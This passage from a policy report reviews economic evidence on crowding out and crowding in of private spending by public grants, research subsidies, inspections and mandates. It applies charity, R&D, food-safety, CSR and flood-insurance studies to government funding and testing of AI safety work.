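Andreoni and colleagues found much less crowding out in their own study of 5,071 applications to a British programme that gave lottery money to charities. Between 2002 and early 2006, about 61% of the applicants received a grant, typically around £139,000. The researchers tracked the total income of successful and unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision. The two groups' incomes had been growing at similar rates beforehand, so the unsuccessful charities are a reasonable guide to how the successful ones would have fared without a grant.

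Staff scored each project, but a committee made the final choice. Charities with similar scores could succeed or fail depending on how many others applied at the same meeting, or because the committee wanted to fund a mix of causes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for these borderline cases, where luck probably mattered more.

The table shows how much a charity's total income rose for each £1 of grant. A figure of £1 means that other income did not change, and a lower figure means crowding out.

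| Annual income of charity | Applications compared | Over three years | Over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £10,000–£100,000 | All | £0.88 | £1.01 |
| £100,000–£1 million | All | £0.93 | £1.64 |
| £100,000–£1 million | Borderline at the same meeting | £0.48 | £1.11 |

The smaller charities show no clear crowding out or crowding in. For medium-sized charities, the £1.64 suggests crowding in, but the evidence is weak, and the borderline figure of £1.11 could easily differ from £1 by chance. The £0.48 is more surprising because it is significantly below £1. A researcher who looked only at borderline cases and stopped after three years would have reported substantial crowding out, but it had disappeared two years later.

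A grant's effect on other funding can also change over time. Payne describes a study by Gordon of federal money for American schools in poor areas. Local funding did not measurably fall in the first year, but over the next two years it fell by close to a dollar for each federal dollar. By contrast, a young non-profit that uses a grant to expand may attract more private money later.

The British grants may have displaced little because they usually paid for a separate project, often a new one, for which the charity might not have sought other funding. This suggests that a grant for a test nobody was running would crowd out less than general support for an evaluator's existing work. Charities that received grants were also about 27% less likely to disappear from the income records in a given period, and some of those that disappeared had probably closed. Helping organizations survive could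 matter a good deal in a field with few independent evaluators, though the researchers call the evidence for this effect suggestive.

There were no reliable findings for charities with incomes above £1 million. For those above £5 million, the typical grant was less than 1% of annual income, too small for its effect to show up in the accounts. Anyone looking for the effect of a modest public programme in a large AI developer's accounts would face the same difficulty.

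### Grants as a signal

In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2009) models donors who treat a grant as a sign that a charity is good, and finds strong evidence of crowding in. According to de Wit and colleagues, Heutel found a stronger effect for younger charities, which the public knows less well.

A grant should raise a donor's opinion of a new evaluator more than of an established one. Suppose experts give grants to 80% of good applicants and 20% of poor ones. If a donor thinks a new evaluator has a 50% chance of being good, learning of a grant raises that to 80%. If the donor already thinks an established evaluator is 95% likely to be good, the same news raises the figure only to 99%, which will hardly change the size of a gift.

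Donors can learn from refusals too. In this example, a refusal lowers the donor's estimate for the new evaluator from 50% to 20%. If donors hear about refusals, a programme that attracts gifts to the winners may reduce gifts to the applicants it turns down. A comparison between winners and losers, like the one in the lottery study, would then overstate the benefit to charities as a whole.

Government grants should matter most as signals when donors find quality hard to judge. Payne makes this argument about scientific research, where experts usually review proposals before the government funds them. In an earlier study, Payne found that government research grants increased private donations to research-intensive universities but reduced them at other institutions. The reason for this difference isn't obvious, but perhaps donors to the other institutions give for reasons unrelated to research.

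AI safety testing is at least as hard for outsiders to judge as most science. An AISI grant to an evaluator could reassure donors who can't tell a rigorous test from a superficial one. It could also help a developer choose an outside evaluator, and so crowd in the developer's own spending. A foundation with technical staff would learn less from the grant and might mainly conclude that the evaluator now needs less money.

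Public money can make later gifts more useful even if donors learn nothing from it. An evaluator might need secure computers and staff with security clearances before it can run its first test for biological risk. If a grant pays for these, a donor's next £50,000 can all go towards testing. Economists call this seed funding, and Andreoni and colleagues consider it a plausible explanation for crowding in among charities that won lottery grants and started new projects.

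### Donors who move to other causes

A donor who gives less to one charity may give more to another, and studies of individual charities can't detect this shift. In a 2018 study, De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues compared government spending and individual giving by field in 19 countries. The European Research Network on Philanthropy published a summary of the study for charities, *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?*, in March 2026.

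Across 19 countries, the amount people gave was unrelated to government spending, either overall or within a field. But in countries where the government spent more on health and social protection, more people gave to the environment, international aid and culture. The suggested explanation is that people set aside a fairly fixed sum for good causes and move it to wherever the state does less. The countries also differ in wealth, religion and habits of giving, so the comparison can't establish that public spending caused people to shift their giving.

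Studies that follow countries over time can control for some of those differences. IZA World of Labor describes one of 24 wealthy countries from 1981 to 2000, which found that people became less likely to volunteer when public social spending rose. Donations may respond differently from volunteering, and few studies measure both. The review concludes that crowding out exists but is far from complete. It advises governments neither to worry that new spending will largely displace private giving nor to expect private giving to make up for cuts.

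Other evidence on cuts is mixed. De Wit and colleagues report that charities in the United States and Canada raise more money when government support falls. But in Germany, a loss of public funding can start a cycle in which charities find it increasingly hard to attract income. An evaluator that used a government grant to hire staff could face the same problem if the grant ended, particularly if it had let its contacts with other funders lapse.

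If an evaluator receives a government grant, a foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety may likewise fund interpretability research instead. But a company has not set its money aside for good causes, so the finding that donors' total giving holds steady is weak evidence of what developers will do.

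## Government support and company research spending

Companies that receive research subsidies resemble AI developers more closely than donors do. They do research because they expect to profit from it, and they are usually glad to let someone else cover the cost. Governments have wanted to know for decades whether subsidies lead to extra research, so there are hundreds of estimates. The main difference between subsidised research and AI safety work is that subsidised research usually aims at something the company can sell, while safety work is partly a public good.

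### Projects a company would have done anyway

Additionality is the private research spending that would not have happened without a subsidy. Lach (2000) uses simple accounting in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* to show why a grant may produce a lot of additionality or none. Israel's Ministry of Industry and Trade usually paid half of a project's agreed budget and the company had to pay the other half, so a £2 million project would receive a £1 million grant.

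If the company would have done the project anyway, the grant cuts its own spending from £2 million to £1 million, and the crowd-out rate is 100%. If the project was worth doing only with the grant, the company spends £1 million that it would otherwise have kept, and the rate is −100%.

The company's other projects may change too. A laboratory built for the subsidised project might make a second one worthwhile. On the other hand, a company that is short of engineers might have to close an existing project to staff the new one. In the table, this other project costs £1.5 million:

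| Would the company have done the subsidised project anyway? | Other project | Change in the company's own spending | Crowd-out rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No change | −£1.0 million | 100% |
| Yes | Starts | +£0.5 million | −50% |
| No | No change | +£1.0 million | −100% |
| No | Stops | −£0.5 million | 50% |
| No | Starts | +£2.5 million | −250% |

In the second row, the company needs £0.5 million more than the grant has freed. Lach suggests the company might raise this money more cheaply because winning a grant impresses lenders.

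The effect of a grant on private spending also depends on the share of the cost that the state covers. Ugur and Trushin (2018), in *Asymmetric information and heterogeneous effects of R&D subsidies*, list the rates that the British agency Innovate UK paid in 2014. A large company could get 25% of the cost of experimental development, so each £1 of grant came with £3 of the company's money. For fundamental research, the agency could pay 100%. A grant that covers the whole cost of a project, such as an alignment project at a developer, adds nothing to private spending even when the project is entirely new, unless it leads the company to fund other work.

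Lach notes that officials are under pressure not to appear to waste public money, so they may favour projects that are likely to succeed, which are often the ones a company would have paid for itself. Scott Wallsten, an economist who studied American grants to small companies, similarly complained in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a subsidy programme can look successful because it backs projects that needed no subsidy. An official choosing between a developer's half-built testing tool and a speculative idea in alignment would be tempted to fund the tool for the same reason.

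In this early version of the Israeli study, each extra dollar of subsidy raised companies' own research spending by 41 cents in the long run. If every grant had gone to a project that needed it, and nothing else had changed, the increase would have been a dollar. The 41-cent average would result if about 70% of the money went to such projects and 30% to projects that would have gone ahead anyway. The true split is harder to work out because, as Lach points out, some companies slowed or closed other projects after winning a grant.

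### Pooled estimates

Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined the results of 52 studies, adjusting for differences in samples and methods and for the tendency of researchers and journals to favor striking results. They found that subsidies did not crowd out companies' own research spending but did not substantially increase it either, so on average a pound of subsidy raised total research spending by about a pound.

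The follow-up paper, *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022), found that an extra dollar of public support led to about 7.5 cents of extra private research spending, a crowd-out rate of −7.5%. This figure comes from an estimated elasticity of about 0.015, meaning that a 1% rise in the subsidy increases a company's own research spending by about 0.015%. Subsidies were about a fifth as large as companies' own research spending, so a company that spends $100 of its own money would receive about $20. Another $1 of subsidy is a 5% rise, which increases the company's own spending by 5 × 0.015%, or 0.075%, which is 7.5 cents.

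The subsidy elasticity comes from only 32 estimates in six studies. The 2016 study estimated it at 0.003, which works out to 1.5 cents by the same arithmetic. Both figures are close to zero, and the difference between them may not be meaningful.

An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* (Ugur and Trushin, 2022) reports that 40–45% of the estimates in earlier reviews show either no additionality or crowding out. Most of these are probably cases of no detectable change, since only 8.4% of the 347 subsidy estimates that Dimos and colleagues collected showed a statistically significant fall in private spending. Dimos and colleagues also warn that many studies are too small to detect effects of the size they found. With no additionality, companies' own spending is unchanged, so the whole subsidy still adds to total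 research spending.

As with charities, companies that win grants might have grown anyway. Dimos and colleagues found larger effects in studies that did not correct for this, and smaller effects in studies that tracked companies before and after a grant and compared them with companies that received none.

The findings have also changed over time. *Public R&D policies and Private R&D investment* (2014), a review from the Enterprise Research Centre, describes a shift from early reports of crowding out to later reports that subsidies stimulate private research. Dimos and colleagues suspect that part of this shift may reflect what researchers found interesting, with crowding out the novel result at first and positive results more appealing later. But the effect of subsidies still grew over time after Dimos and colleagues adjusted for this, perhaps because agencies became better at choosing projects.

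### American grants and a Czech cut-off

The best-known finding of full crowding out comes from *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000). Wallsten studied the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which American federal agencies fund research at small companies. Companies that do more research win more of these grants, so a simple correlation can't show which causes which. Wallsten estimated several equations together to separate the two effects, and found that the grants replaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar.

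Later work on the same programme is more favourable. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020), an American think tank that supports public research funding, disputes the idea that federal research crowds out private research. It cites a study by the economist Sabrina Howell in which companies that received a grant doubled their chance of later attracting venture capital. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. According to Lach, the companies in Wallsten's sample were already publicly traded, so they probably had less need of a grant to impress investors.

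*Crowding in or crowding out?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2025) used a better method to find out what companies would have done without a grant. It studied ALFA, a Czech programme that paid out about €340 million between 2011 and 2018. Independent evaluators scored each proposal, and the agency funded those above a cut-off. Projects just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally good, as with the borderline applications for British lottery grants, so any difference in later spending should come mostly from the subsidy.

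In companies with fewer than 250 employees, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 units of additional research spending. If that total includes the subsidy itself, as it appears to, companies added about 1.3 units of their own, a crowd-out rate of −130%. The increase outlasted the projects, although later subsidies from the same agency may have helped. In larger companies, private research spending fell. *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes large companies as replacing their own money with public money and moving some spending from running costs to equipment, with little effect after the project ended.

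More spending did not clearly lead to better results. The smaller companies' sales rose for a while, but the published study found no positive effect on patents, or on sales and productivity in the longer term. The grants were small relative to the companies, so such effects would have been hard to detect. A funder of AI safety research would also find it hard to detect results, with no equivalent of patents or sales to count.

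### Defence research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked at whole industries. Governments sometimes support struggling industries, which makes subsidies look less effective than they are, and sometimes thriving ones, which makes them look more effective. Moretti and colleagues used changes in national defence budgets as their instrument, since these mostly follow wars, terrorist attacks and elections. When the United States increased military research after the attacks of September 2001, aerospace companies gained far more than textile companies, for reasons that had little to do with either industry's prospects.

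Across 26 industries in 26 countries, a 10% rise in government funding for company research raised private research spending by about 5% the following year. At average levels of spending, this means about $6 of extra private spending for each extra public dollar. Among individual French companies, each extra public euro raised private spending by about €0.85, with a 95% range from slight crowding out to about €1.80. The industry figure may be higher because companies build on or compete with research done by others in their industry.

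The $6 figure is easy to misuse because it reflects how much more companies than governments spend on research in the average industry. In American aerospace, where public and private spending were much closer, the same elasticity implies only about 64 cents of extra private spending per defence dollar. Applied to AI safety, the elasticity would imply that each extra dollar for AISI leads Anthropic to spend roughly $3 to $6 more on safety computing alone, which is hard to believe.

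Defence companies may also respond to government support because they hope for later sales to the government, a reason AI developers mostly lack. A company that helps design a new aircraft, for example, may hope to sell hundreds of them to the air force. Moretti and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at military purchases and wages, and neither predicted private research. They conclude that expected sales are probably not the main explanation, but they can't rule them out.

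A second defence study found a smaller response than the cross-industry estimate. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) summarises work by Pallante, Russo and Roventini on American states from 1968 to 2017, in which a 1% rise in military research funding increased private research by 0.11% to 0.14%. This is close to the French result of 0.12% but several times the pooled elasticity of 0.015.

Correcting for selection raised the estimates in the defence study but tended to lower them in the studies that Dimos and colleagues pooled. A likely reason is that grant competitions favour strong companies, while industrial policy often favours weak industries. If so, the direction of the error depends on how the government chooses which companies to support. AISI picks the most powerful models to test, so a simple comparison would probably overstate its benefit.

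### Small and large companies

As in the Czech Republic, subsidies in Israel affected small and large companies differently. In the published version of the study, Lach (2002) reports that one shekel of subsidy led small companies to spend 11 more shekels of their own, while large companies spent less, but not by a statistically significant amount. Most of the money went to large companies, so the average increase was only 0.23 shekels, which was also not statistically significant.

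Eleven shekels is a suspiciously large response, because the duty to match the grant explains only one of them. The other ten would have to come from further projects that the grant made possible, or from rapid growth that the comparison did not control for.

In Britain, Ugur and Trushin followed 43,650 companies from 1998 to 2012. Over 85% of government subsidies went to large, old and research-intensive companies, which did no additional research as a result. Subsidies increased research at companies that were small, young or further behind the leaders in their industry, but these companies received little of the money. An earlier paper, from 2018, used other statistical methods on the same companies and found that subsidies reduced private research at the older and larger ones.

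Bajgar and Srholec suggest three reasons for the difference. Small companies find it harder to borrow, so a grant can pay for research they could not otherwise afford. A large company runs many projects and can apply for a grant with one it was going to do anyway. A grant is also a stronger signal to investors about a small company than about a large one.

The evidence is mixed. Dimos and colleagues found weak signs that subsidies do less for small companies than for large ones, and Moretti and colleagues found a similar pattern in France, though their estimates were very imprecise. Access to finance may matter more than size itself, in which case a small company with rich backers would respond like a large one.

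The leading AI developers can raise billions of dollars and already do a great deal of research, so on these results a general research subsidy would probably add little. But the large companies in these studies were probably already doing most of the research that was profitable for them, and the subsidies were mostly for that kind of research. A grant restricted to safety work with little private return could still increase the total amount of safety work, because a developer may leave much of it undone. Small independent evaluators, at least if they are short of money, are more like the Czech companies that responded strongly to subsidies.

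Subsidies may be less effective for basic alignment research. Ugur and Trushin found that subsidies added less when the research was basic than when it was close to a product, which they attribute to companies' dislike of uncertain returns. Earlier studies disagree about this. Subsidies also added less in bad years, and the 2018 paper found crowding out after both the dot-com crash and the financial crisis. If investors lost interest in AI, developers might use public money to replace their own safety spending just when governments most wanted them to maintain it.

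### When researchers are scarce

All of these estimates measure research spending, most of which goes on salaries. If qualified people are scarce, extra money may raise their pay without producing much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that American government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may therefore be 30% to 50% too high.

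The correction is large enough to change the pooled result. Dimos and colleagues' figure implies that a public dollar raises total research spending by about $1.075. If this figure overstates the increase in research by 30% to 50%, the dollar adds only about 72 to 83 cents' worth of research at the old rates of pay, which means crowding out of 17% to 28% instead of slight crowding in.

Suppose that developers employ 500 safety researchers at a cost of £400,000 each, or £200 million in all, and that nobody else can do the work. A new state institute then spends £20 million on staff. If the developers keep their budgets fixed, competition raises the cost of a researcher to £440,000, and the institute hires about 45 people, leaving the developers with about 455. The crowd-out rate is zero when measured in money, because the developers' spending has not changed, but 100% when measured in people,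 because everyone the institute hires would otherwise have worked for a developer. If the developers had spent more to keep their staff, the spending figures would have shown crowding in.

In practice, higher pay attracts some new people. If a 10% rise in pay brings 5% more researchers into the field, the institute's £20 million raises pay by about 6.5% and the number of researchers from 500 to about 516. At the old salary, the same money would have paid for 50 additional researchers instead of about 16.

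When government funding raises researchers' salaries, developers that receive none of it also pay more. Goolsbee concludes that the funding directly crowds out research at such companies. Studies that compare subsidised companies with unsubsidised ones may therefore overstate a subsidy's effect, because the subsidy may have reduced research in the unsubsidised group.

It is therefore crucial how quickly new people arrive. In Moretti and colleagues' data, the number of research workers rose by more than their pay when government funding increased, which suggests that people could move into an industry fairly easily. But this pattern comes mainly from simple correlations, and the corrected estimates were mostly too imprecise to confirm it. It also matters where the new people worked before. An institute that hires from capability research or another branch of science adds to AI safety work,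 while one that hires from a developer's safety team may only move the work.

The scarcity of researchers probably matters more in AI safety than in most fields. A budget too small to affect physicists' pay nationally could noticeably raise pay among the few people who have tested advanced models for dangerous abilities. Computing softens the effect, because a small institute's purchases will hardly change the price of chips, and Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on computing as on staff in the first half of 2026. AI systems would also soften it if they took over more of the research, but for now extra chips are a poor substitute for experienced testers.

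Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them. The same argument would favour spending some AI safety money on training new researchers. A government that expanded its institute before they were trained would have to compete for existing researchers.

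### Research the state does itself

The estimates so far concern money paid to companies, but a government safety institute mostly does its own work. Two of the main reasons for crowding in therefore don't apply. A government test doesn't fund projects the developer could not otherwise afford, and it doesn't require the developer to match the government's spending. Any crowding in has to come from the work itself, for example because the results are useful or alarming.

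Public research can help companies. ITIF argues that advances in science and engineering make private development more productive, and the Enterprise Research Centre's review finds that university research typically increases private research. The effect of government laboratories is less clear. Moretti and colleagues' main estimates exclude research at universities and in the state's own laboratories. When they added spending on this research, they found that it had no significant effect on private research. This is probably their closest estimate to the case of a government AI safety institute, but it is weak because they added the spending only to check their main result and had no instrument for it. The estimate also combines universities with state laboratories.

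Moretti and colleagues also found that when one government paid for more company research, companies in the same industry abroad generally did more of their own. When companies increased research with their own money, foreign rivals either did not respond or cut back. Moretti and colleagues suggest this difference may arise because publicly funded research is more basic, or because governments require companies to publish it. If they are right, an institute that publishes its methods should attract more private work than an institute that sends confidential findings to a single developer, and American companies should get some of the benefit of British work.

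Publication can also discourage private work. Lach cites an argument by the economists Paul David and Bronwyn Hall that companies may cut research in areas the government funds, because they expect the results to become public and the profits to shrink. For example, a company planning to sell software that detects misuse of AI models might drop the project if it heard AISI was about to release a similar tool for free.

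However, a developer can spend less while doing more work. Suppose it runs ten tests at £1 million each, and an institute then publishes software that halves the cost of a test. If the developer responds by running fifteen tests, its spending falls from £10 million to £7.5 million even though it runs 50% more tests. Its spending would show crowding in only if it ran more than twenty.

University science usually needs years of further work before anyone can sell the result, so companies have to spend money to benefit from it. An institute's alignment research is probably similar, because a developer has to adapt a new method to its own models. Government testing of a finished model is more like a safety inspection, because it creates further work only if it finds a flaw.

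## Inspections and safety rules in other industries

The US government has tested raw chicken for Salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, since the late 1990s. These tests resemble government testing of AI models in that the state checks a finished product at its own expense and leaves the company to deal with whatever it finds. The rules for chicken also changed several times within ten years, so researchers could compare how the same plants behaved under weaker and stronger inspection.

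### Testing chicken with and without publicity

Under a 1996 rule, the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) took 51 samples at a time from a plant's chicken carcasses and passed the plant if no more than 12 contained Salmonella. FSIS chose this limit so that a plant with the industry's baseline level of contamination would pass 80% of the time, and it could tighten the limit only if contamination fell. Ollinger and Bovay point out in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* that a company that preferred an easy limit had no reason to do better unless a customer demanded it.

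Failing cost a plant little. After three failures in a row it faced closer supervision but could keep producing, and in 2001 a federal court ruled that FSIS could not shut a plant because of poor Salmonella results. By 2005, 14% of samples tested positive, up from less than 10% in 2000. FSIS put on more pressure in three steps:

- In 2003 it proposed to publish each plant's results, but later withdrew the idea. In 2004 it promised closer supervision of the worst plants.
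- In 2006 it sorted plants into three categories, with no more than 6 positive samples out of 51 in the top one. It threatened to publish chicken plants' results unless 90% of them reached the top category.
- In 2008 it began to name the chicken plants outside the top category.

Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 plants from 2000 to 2010 and applied the 2006 categories to the earlier years as well. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the percentage of yearly results in the top category, with plants grouped by how often they had reached it before 2004.

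| Years | Always at top level before 2004 | More than half the time | Half the time or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–03 | 100% | 72% | 27% |
| 2004–05 | 61% | 52% | 47% |
| 2006–07 | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| 2008–10 | 90% | 89% | 87% |

The second row is poor evidence that good plants relaxed, although it looks like crowding out. After FSIS announced that it would concentrate on the worst plants, those plants improved and the best ones got worse. But Ollinger and Bovay sorted the plants by their earlier results, and a plant that had a lucky run before 2004 would probably have done worse afterwards whatever FSIS did.

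Luck can't explain why all three groups improved together after 2006. After adjusting for recalls, news coverage, prices and a rising trend in contamination, Ollinger and Bovay estimate that the share of positive samples fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after the threat and by another 3 to 5 points once FSIS began naming plants, so most of the improvement came before any names were published.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because FSIS inspected all but the tiniest plants. Pork and ground beef plants, which FSIS did not threaten with publicity, showed no similar response, but their contamination had followed a different trend. FSIS also made other changes in 2006, including closer supervision and more sharing of genetic data that could trace an outbreak to a plant. Ollinger and Bovay consider these changes too minor to explain the improvement.

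Many plants went further than FSIS asked. After the threat, plants were 23 to 37 percentage points more likely to stay within limits of four, two or even one positive sample, though none of these limits had legal significance. Customers were probably a major reason, since about two-thirds of chicken plants already had contracts with buyers that set stricter standards than the government's. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety*, plants with such contracts tended to have less Salmonella.

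Plants with the worst early records did not improve measurably when FSIS began publishing names in 2008. Ollinger and Bovay suggest that these plants sold to less demanding buyers and that extra supervision cost them less than producing cleaner chicken. The effect of publicity therefore depends on whether customers care about the result. Few customers would change AI supplier over a danger to strangers, so publishing a poor result on biological risk might do little unless the developer also feared a law or a scandal.

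AI standards could repeat a problem with how FSIS set its limit. If officials base a minimum on what developers already do, and tighten it only when the whole industry improves, each developer has a reason to hope the industry doesn't improve. The standards for internal controls due in January 2027 under the White House accord would have this problem if officials based them on current practice.

### Promises to self-police

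A government with few inspectors might prefer to let companies check themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies that promise to do so follow through, using a sample of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. This is a form of crowding in, since more public checking went with more effective private checking. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

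They also found that plants were more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of punishment. This is harder to interpret, because companies that volunteer before anyone threatens them may be the ones that already cared most. If so, a gentler regulator would not make the others more reliable. A company may also promise under threat just to make the threat go away.

AI developers' promises in the White House accord are similar in some ways. On this evidence, hiring an outside auditor by the deadline is a poor predictor of how thoroughly a developer will check its own models in later years. Whether someone keeps checking its rivals too should matter more, and a single institute can do that more easily than auditors who each work for one company.

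Companies' own tests for a dangerous strain of the bacterium E. coli in ground beef once crowded out testing by FSIS. FSIS's *E. coli O157:H7 Contamination of Beef Products* (2002) explains that inspectors usually did not collect samples at plants that took certain precautions, including doing their own testing. FSIS decided to end this exemption after it found contamination problems at some of these plants. Its revised instructions state that no plant producing raw ground beef is exempt.

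The exemption had given companies a reason to test, because a plant that tested could avoid a government sample. Ending the exemption removed that reason, but plants still had a legal duty to verify that their safety plans worked, and FSIS recommended testing as a way to do so.

FSIS could not have judged how well a plant was doing by counting its tests. In 1999 the agency switched to a method about four times as sensitive, and the share of its own ground beef samples that tested positive rose from 0.149% to 0.797%. FSIS thought the earlier rate was low more because of the method and sample size than because the bacterium was rare. A company could have run hundreds of tests with the old method and honestly reported that its beef was clean. An AI institute that excused developers who did their own testing would need to know a lot about those tests, and the best way to learn might be to run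 some itself.

The same notice let one company rely on another's safety controls. A plant that ground beef could decide it needed no further steps against E. coli if it bought only from suppliers with proven controls and kept records showing that this worked. This avoids duplicated effort, as when a downstream firm buys a well-tested AI model, but it is safe only if the supplier's controls work for what the buyer does with the product. Grinding beef makes this difficult because it spreads bacteria from the surface into the middle, where ordinary cooking may not kill them.

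None of this directly shows whether companies test less once the state starts testing. The closest figures come from *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004), a national survey of slaughterhouses and processing plants. Between 1996 and 2000, the industry spent about $380 million a year, plus $570 million in long-term investments, to comply with the 1996 rule. It also invested $360 million in safety measures that the rule did not require, nearly 40% of all its long-term safety investment. The survey can't show whether this voluntary investment would have been larger without the rule.

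### Companies that already exceeded a new minimum

Since April 2014, India has required larger companies to spend 2% of their average profits over three years on social causes such as education and health. Some companies were already spending more than that, so researchers can study how they responded when the minimum became compulsory. Tantri (2023), in *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, compares spending in the five years before and after the law.

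Companies that had spent less than 2% of profits raised their spending from 0.7% to 2.2%, while those that had spent more cut back from 10.8% to about 3.6%. Total spending still rose by 82%, because the law brought in so many companies that had been giving little or nothing. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, collected figures for a group of large companies by hand and also found that companies both above and below 2% moved towards it.

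The fall from 10.8% to 3.6% is a cut of two-thirds, but the law probably caused only part of it. Some heavy spenders were exempt, and they cut back sharply too. The companies under the law cut their spending by 7.87 million rupees more than the exempt companies did, about 30% of the earlier average. This is the better estimate of the law's effect because it leaves out cuts that would have happened anyway. It could still be too low. If social spending stopped impressing customers once so many companies had to do it, the law may also have discouraged spending by the exempt companies.

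Tantri's explanation is that customers and investors had taken voluntary spending as a sign that a company was virtuous and made good products. Once spending was compulsory, it no longer set a company apart. The companies that cut back increased their advertising by about 25%, roughly the amount they had saved. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023) report in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* that these companies' share prices and operating performance still declined, which suggests advertising was a poor replacement.

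Compliance costs may also have contributed. Tantri notes that companies struggled to divide a project into compulsory and voluntary parts, which made any spending above 2% more trouble than before. Enforcement was also weak at first. Columbia Business School reports that 37 of India's 100 largest companies were still spending less than 2% two years after the law took effect.

The models earlier in this report treated the private return on safety work as fixed when the government intervenes. The Indian evidence suggests that a mandate can reduce that return. A developer that is the only one to have outside experts test its models can use the tests to win cautious customers, but it loses that advantage if every developer has to do the same. A careful developer might then move money from testing to marketing, as the Indian companies did.

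The cut may be smaller in AI, because a developer that tests its models finds faults that would have cost it money, while a company that pays for a village school gets little besides goodwill. A careful developer could also still stand out if customers could see how much better its results were. Chicken plants went well past the government's top category when their customers were about to see which plants had missed it. The Indian law set a minimum for spending, and a customer who knows that a company spent 3.6% of its profits learns little about what the money achieved. A law that made AI developers report results on a common scale would preserve more of the reward for exceeding the minimum than one that set how much they had to spend.

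*An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations* (Chipty and Witte, 1997) found that minimum standards for child care could raise both the average and the highest quality in a market when no providers left it. The best providers apparently improved to stay ahead of rivals that the law had forced to catch up. When excessively high standards drove good providers out, both average and top quality could fall.

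The effect also depends on the type of requirement. *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry*, which adjusts for lasting differences between American states, links rules requiring more staff per child to fewer child-care centres. Under those rules, however, existing centres became more likely to earn voluntary accreditation, a mark of quality beyond what the law requires. Rules requiring better-educated staff made accreditation less likely and reduced owners' profits.

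One possible explanation is that the education rules used up the money or qualified people that centres needed for accreditation. AI developers could face the same problem. A law requiring long reports that only experienced safety researchers can write would take those researchers away from voluntary work, even at a developer that wants to do both.

### Disaster aid and flood insurance

Economists have long argued that households buy less protection if they expect the government to help them after a disaster. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, tested this by combining American data from 2000 to 2011 on yearly flood insurance purchases with records of federal grants and low-interest loans to flood victims. Because floods affect both aid and insurance purchases, the researchers used an instrumental variable to isolate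 the effect of the grants.

Grants reduced average insurance coverage the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3% of typical coverage. The average grant was $2,984. Coverage is the amount an insurer might pay after a flood, and a household that gives it up saves only a small fraction of that amount in premiums, so the larger drop in coverage does not imply a crowd-out rate above 100%. Loans had no consistent effect, which fits the theory, since a household has to repay a loan and so still bears most of the loss.

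The grants did not change how many people had insurance, but people bought less coverage. Kousky and colleagues think the number insured probably held steady because anyone who receives aid must buy a policy. A mandate can evidently prevent aid from crowding out the purchase of a policy without preventing it from reducing how much coverage people buy.

A different study, *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US*, found that federal payouts in a county increased the number of policies the next year by 5.2% and their total value by 4.6%. Average coverage per policy therefore fell by about 0.6%, which is consistent with crowding out even though total coverage rose. The rule that recipients must buy insurance could account for some of the new policies, and a recent flood can itself prompt people to buy insurance.

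A company is more likely than a household to calculate what it would lose. Suppose a developer could spend £2 million on more tests that would reduce the chance of a £500 million accident by one percentage point. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the tests would save it £5 million on average, so they would be worth running. If passing a government test protected it from 80% of the damages, the extra tests would save it only £1 million, so it would drop them. The government test would then have crowded out private testing without replacing it.

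Having too little money to pay damages can shield a developer as a law can. If the same developer had only £100 million in assets and insurance, it could not pay more than that whatever a court ordered, and the extra tests would again save it £1 million. The prospect of a government rescue has a similar effect, which Trout calls "charity hazard", the usual term in research on disaster aid (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025).

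Direct evidence on liability shields would be more useful than this arithmetic. The chicken study offers an indirect hint, because Salmonella recalls expose a company to lawsuits as well as lost sales. Each additional recall in the meat and poultry industry was followed by a drop of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points in the share of positive chicken samples the next year. Plants seem to have taken more care just after seeing the consequences of carelessness. We can't tell from these figures how much of that care came from fear of lawsuits and how much from fear of losing customers.

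A shield could also encourage private work if the government made it hard enough to earn. A law might protect developers only if their own testing went well beyond the official test, giving them an incentive to test like the one beef plants had under the old FSIS exemption. The government would then have the same difficulty judging whether the private tests were any good.

### The position of AI testers today

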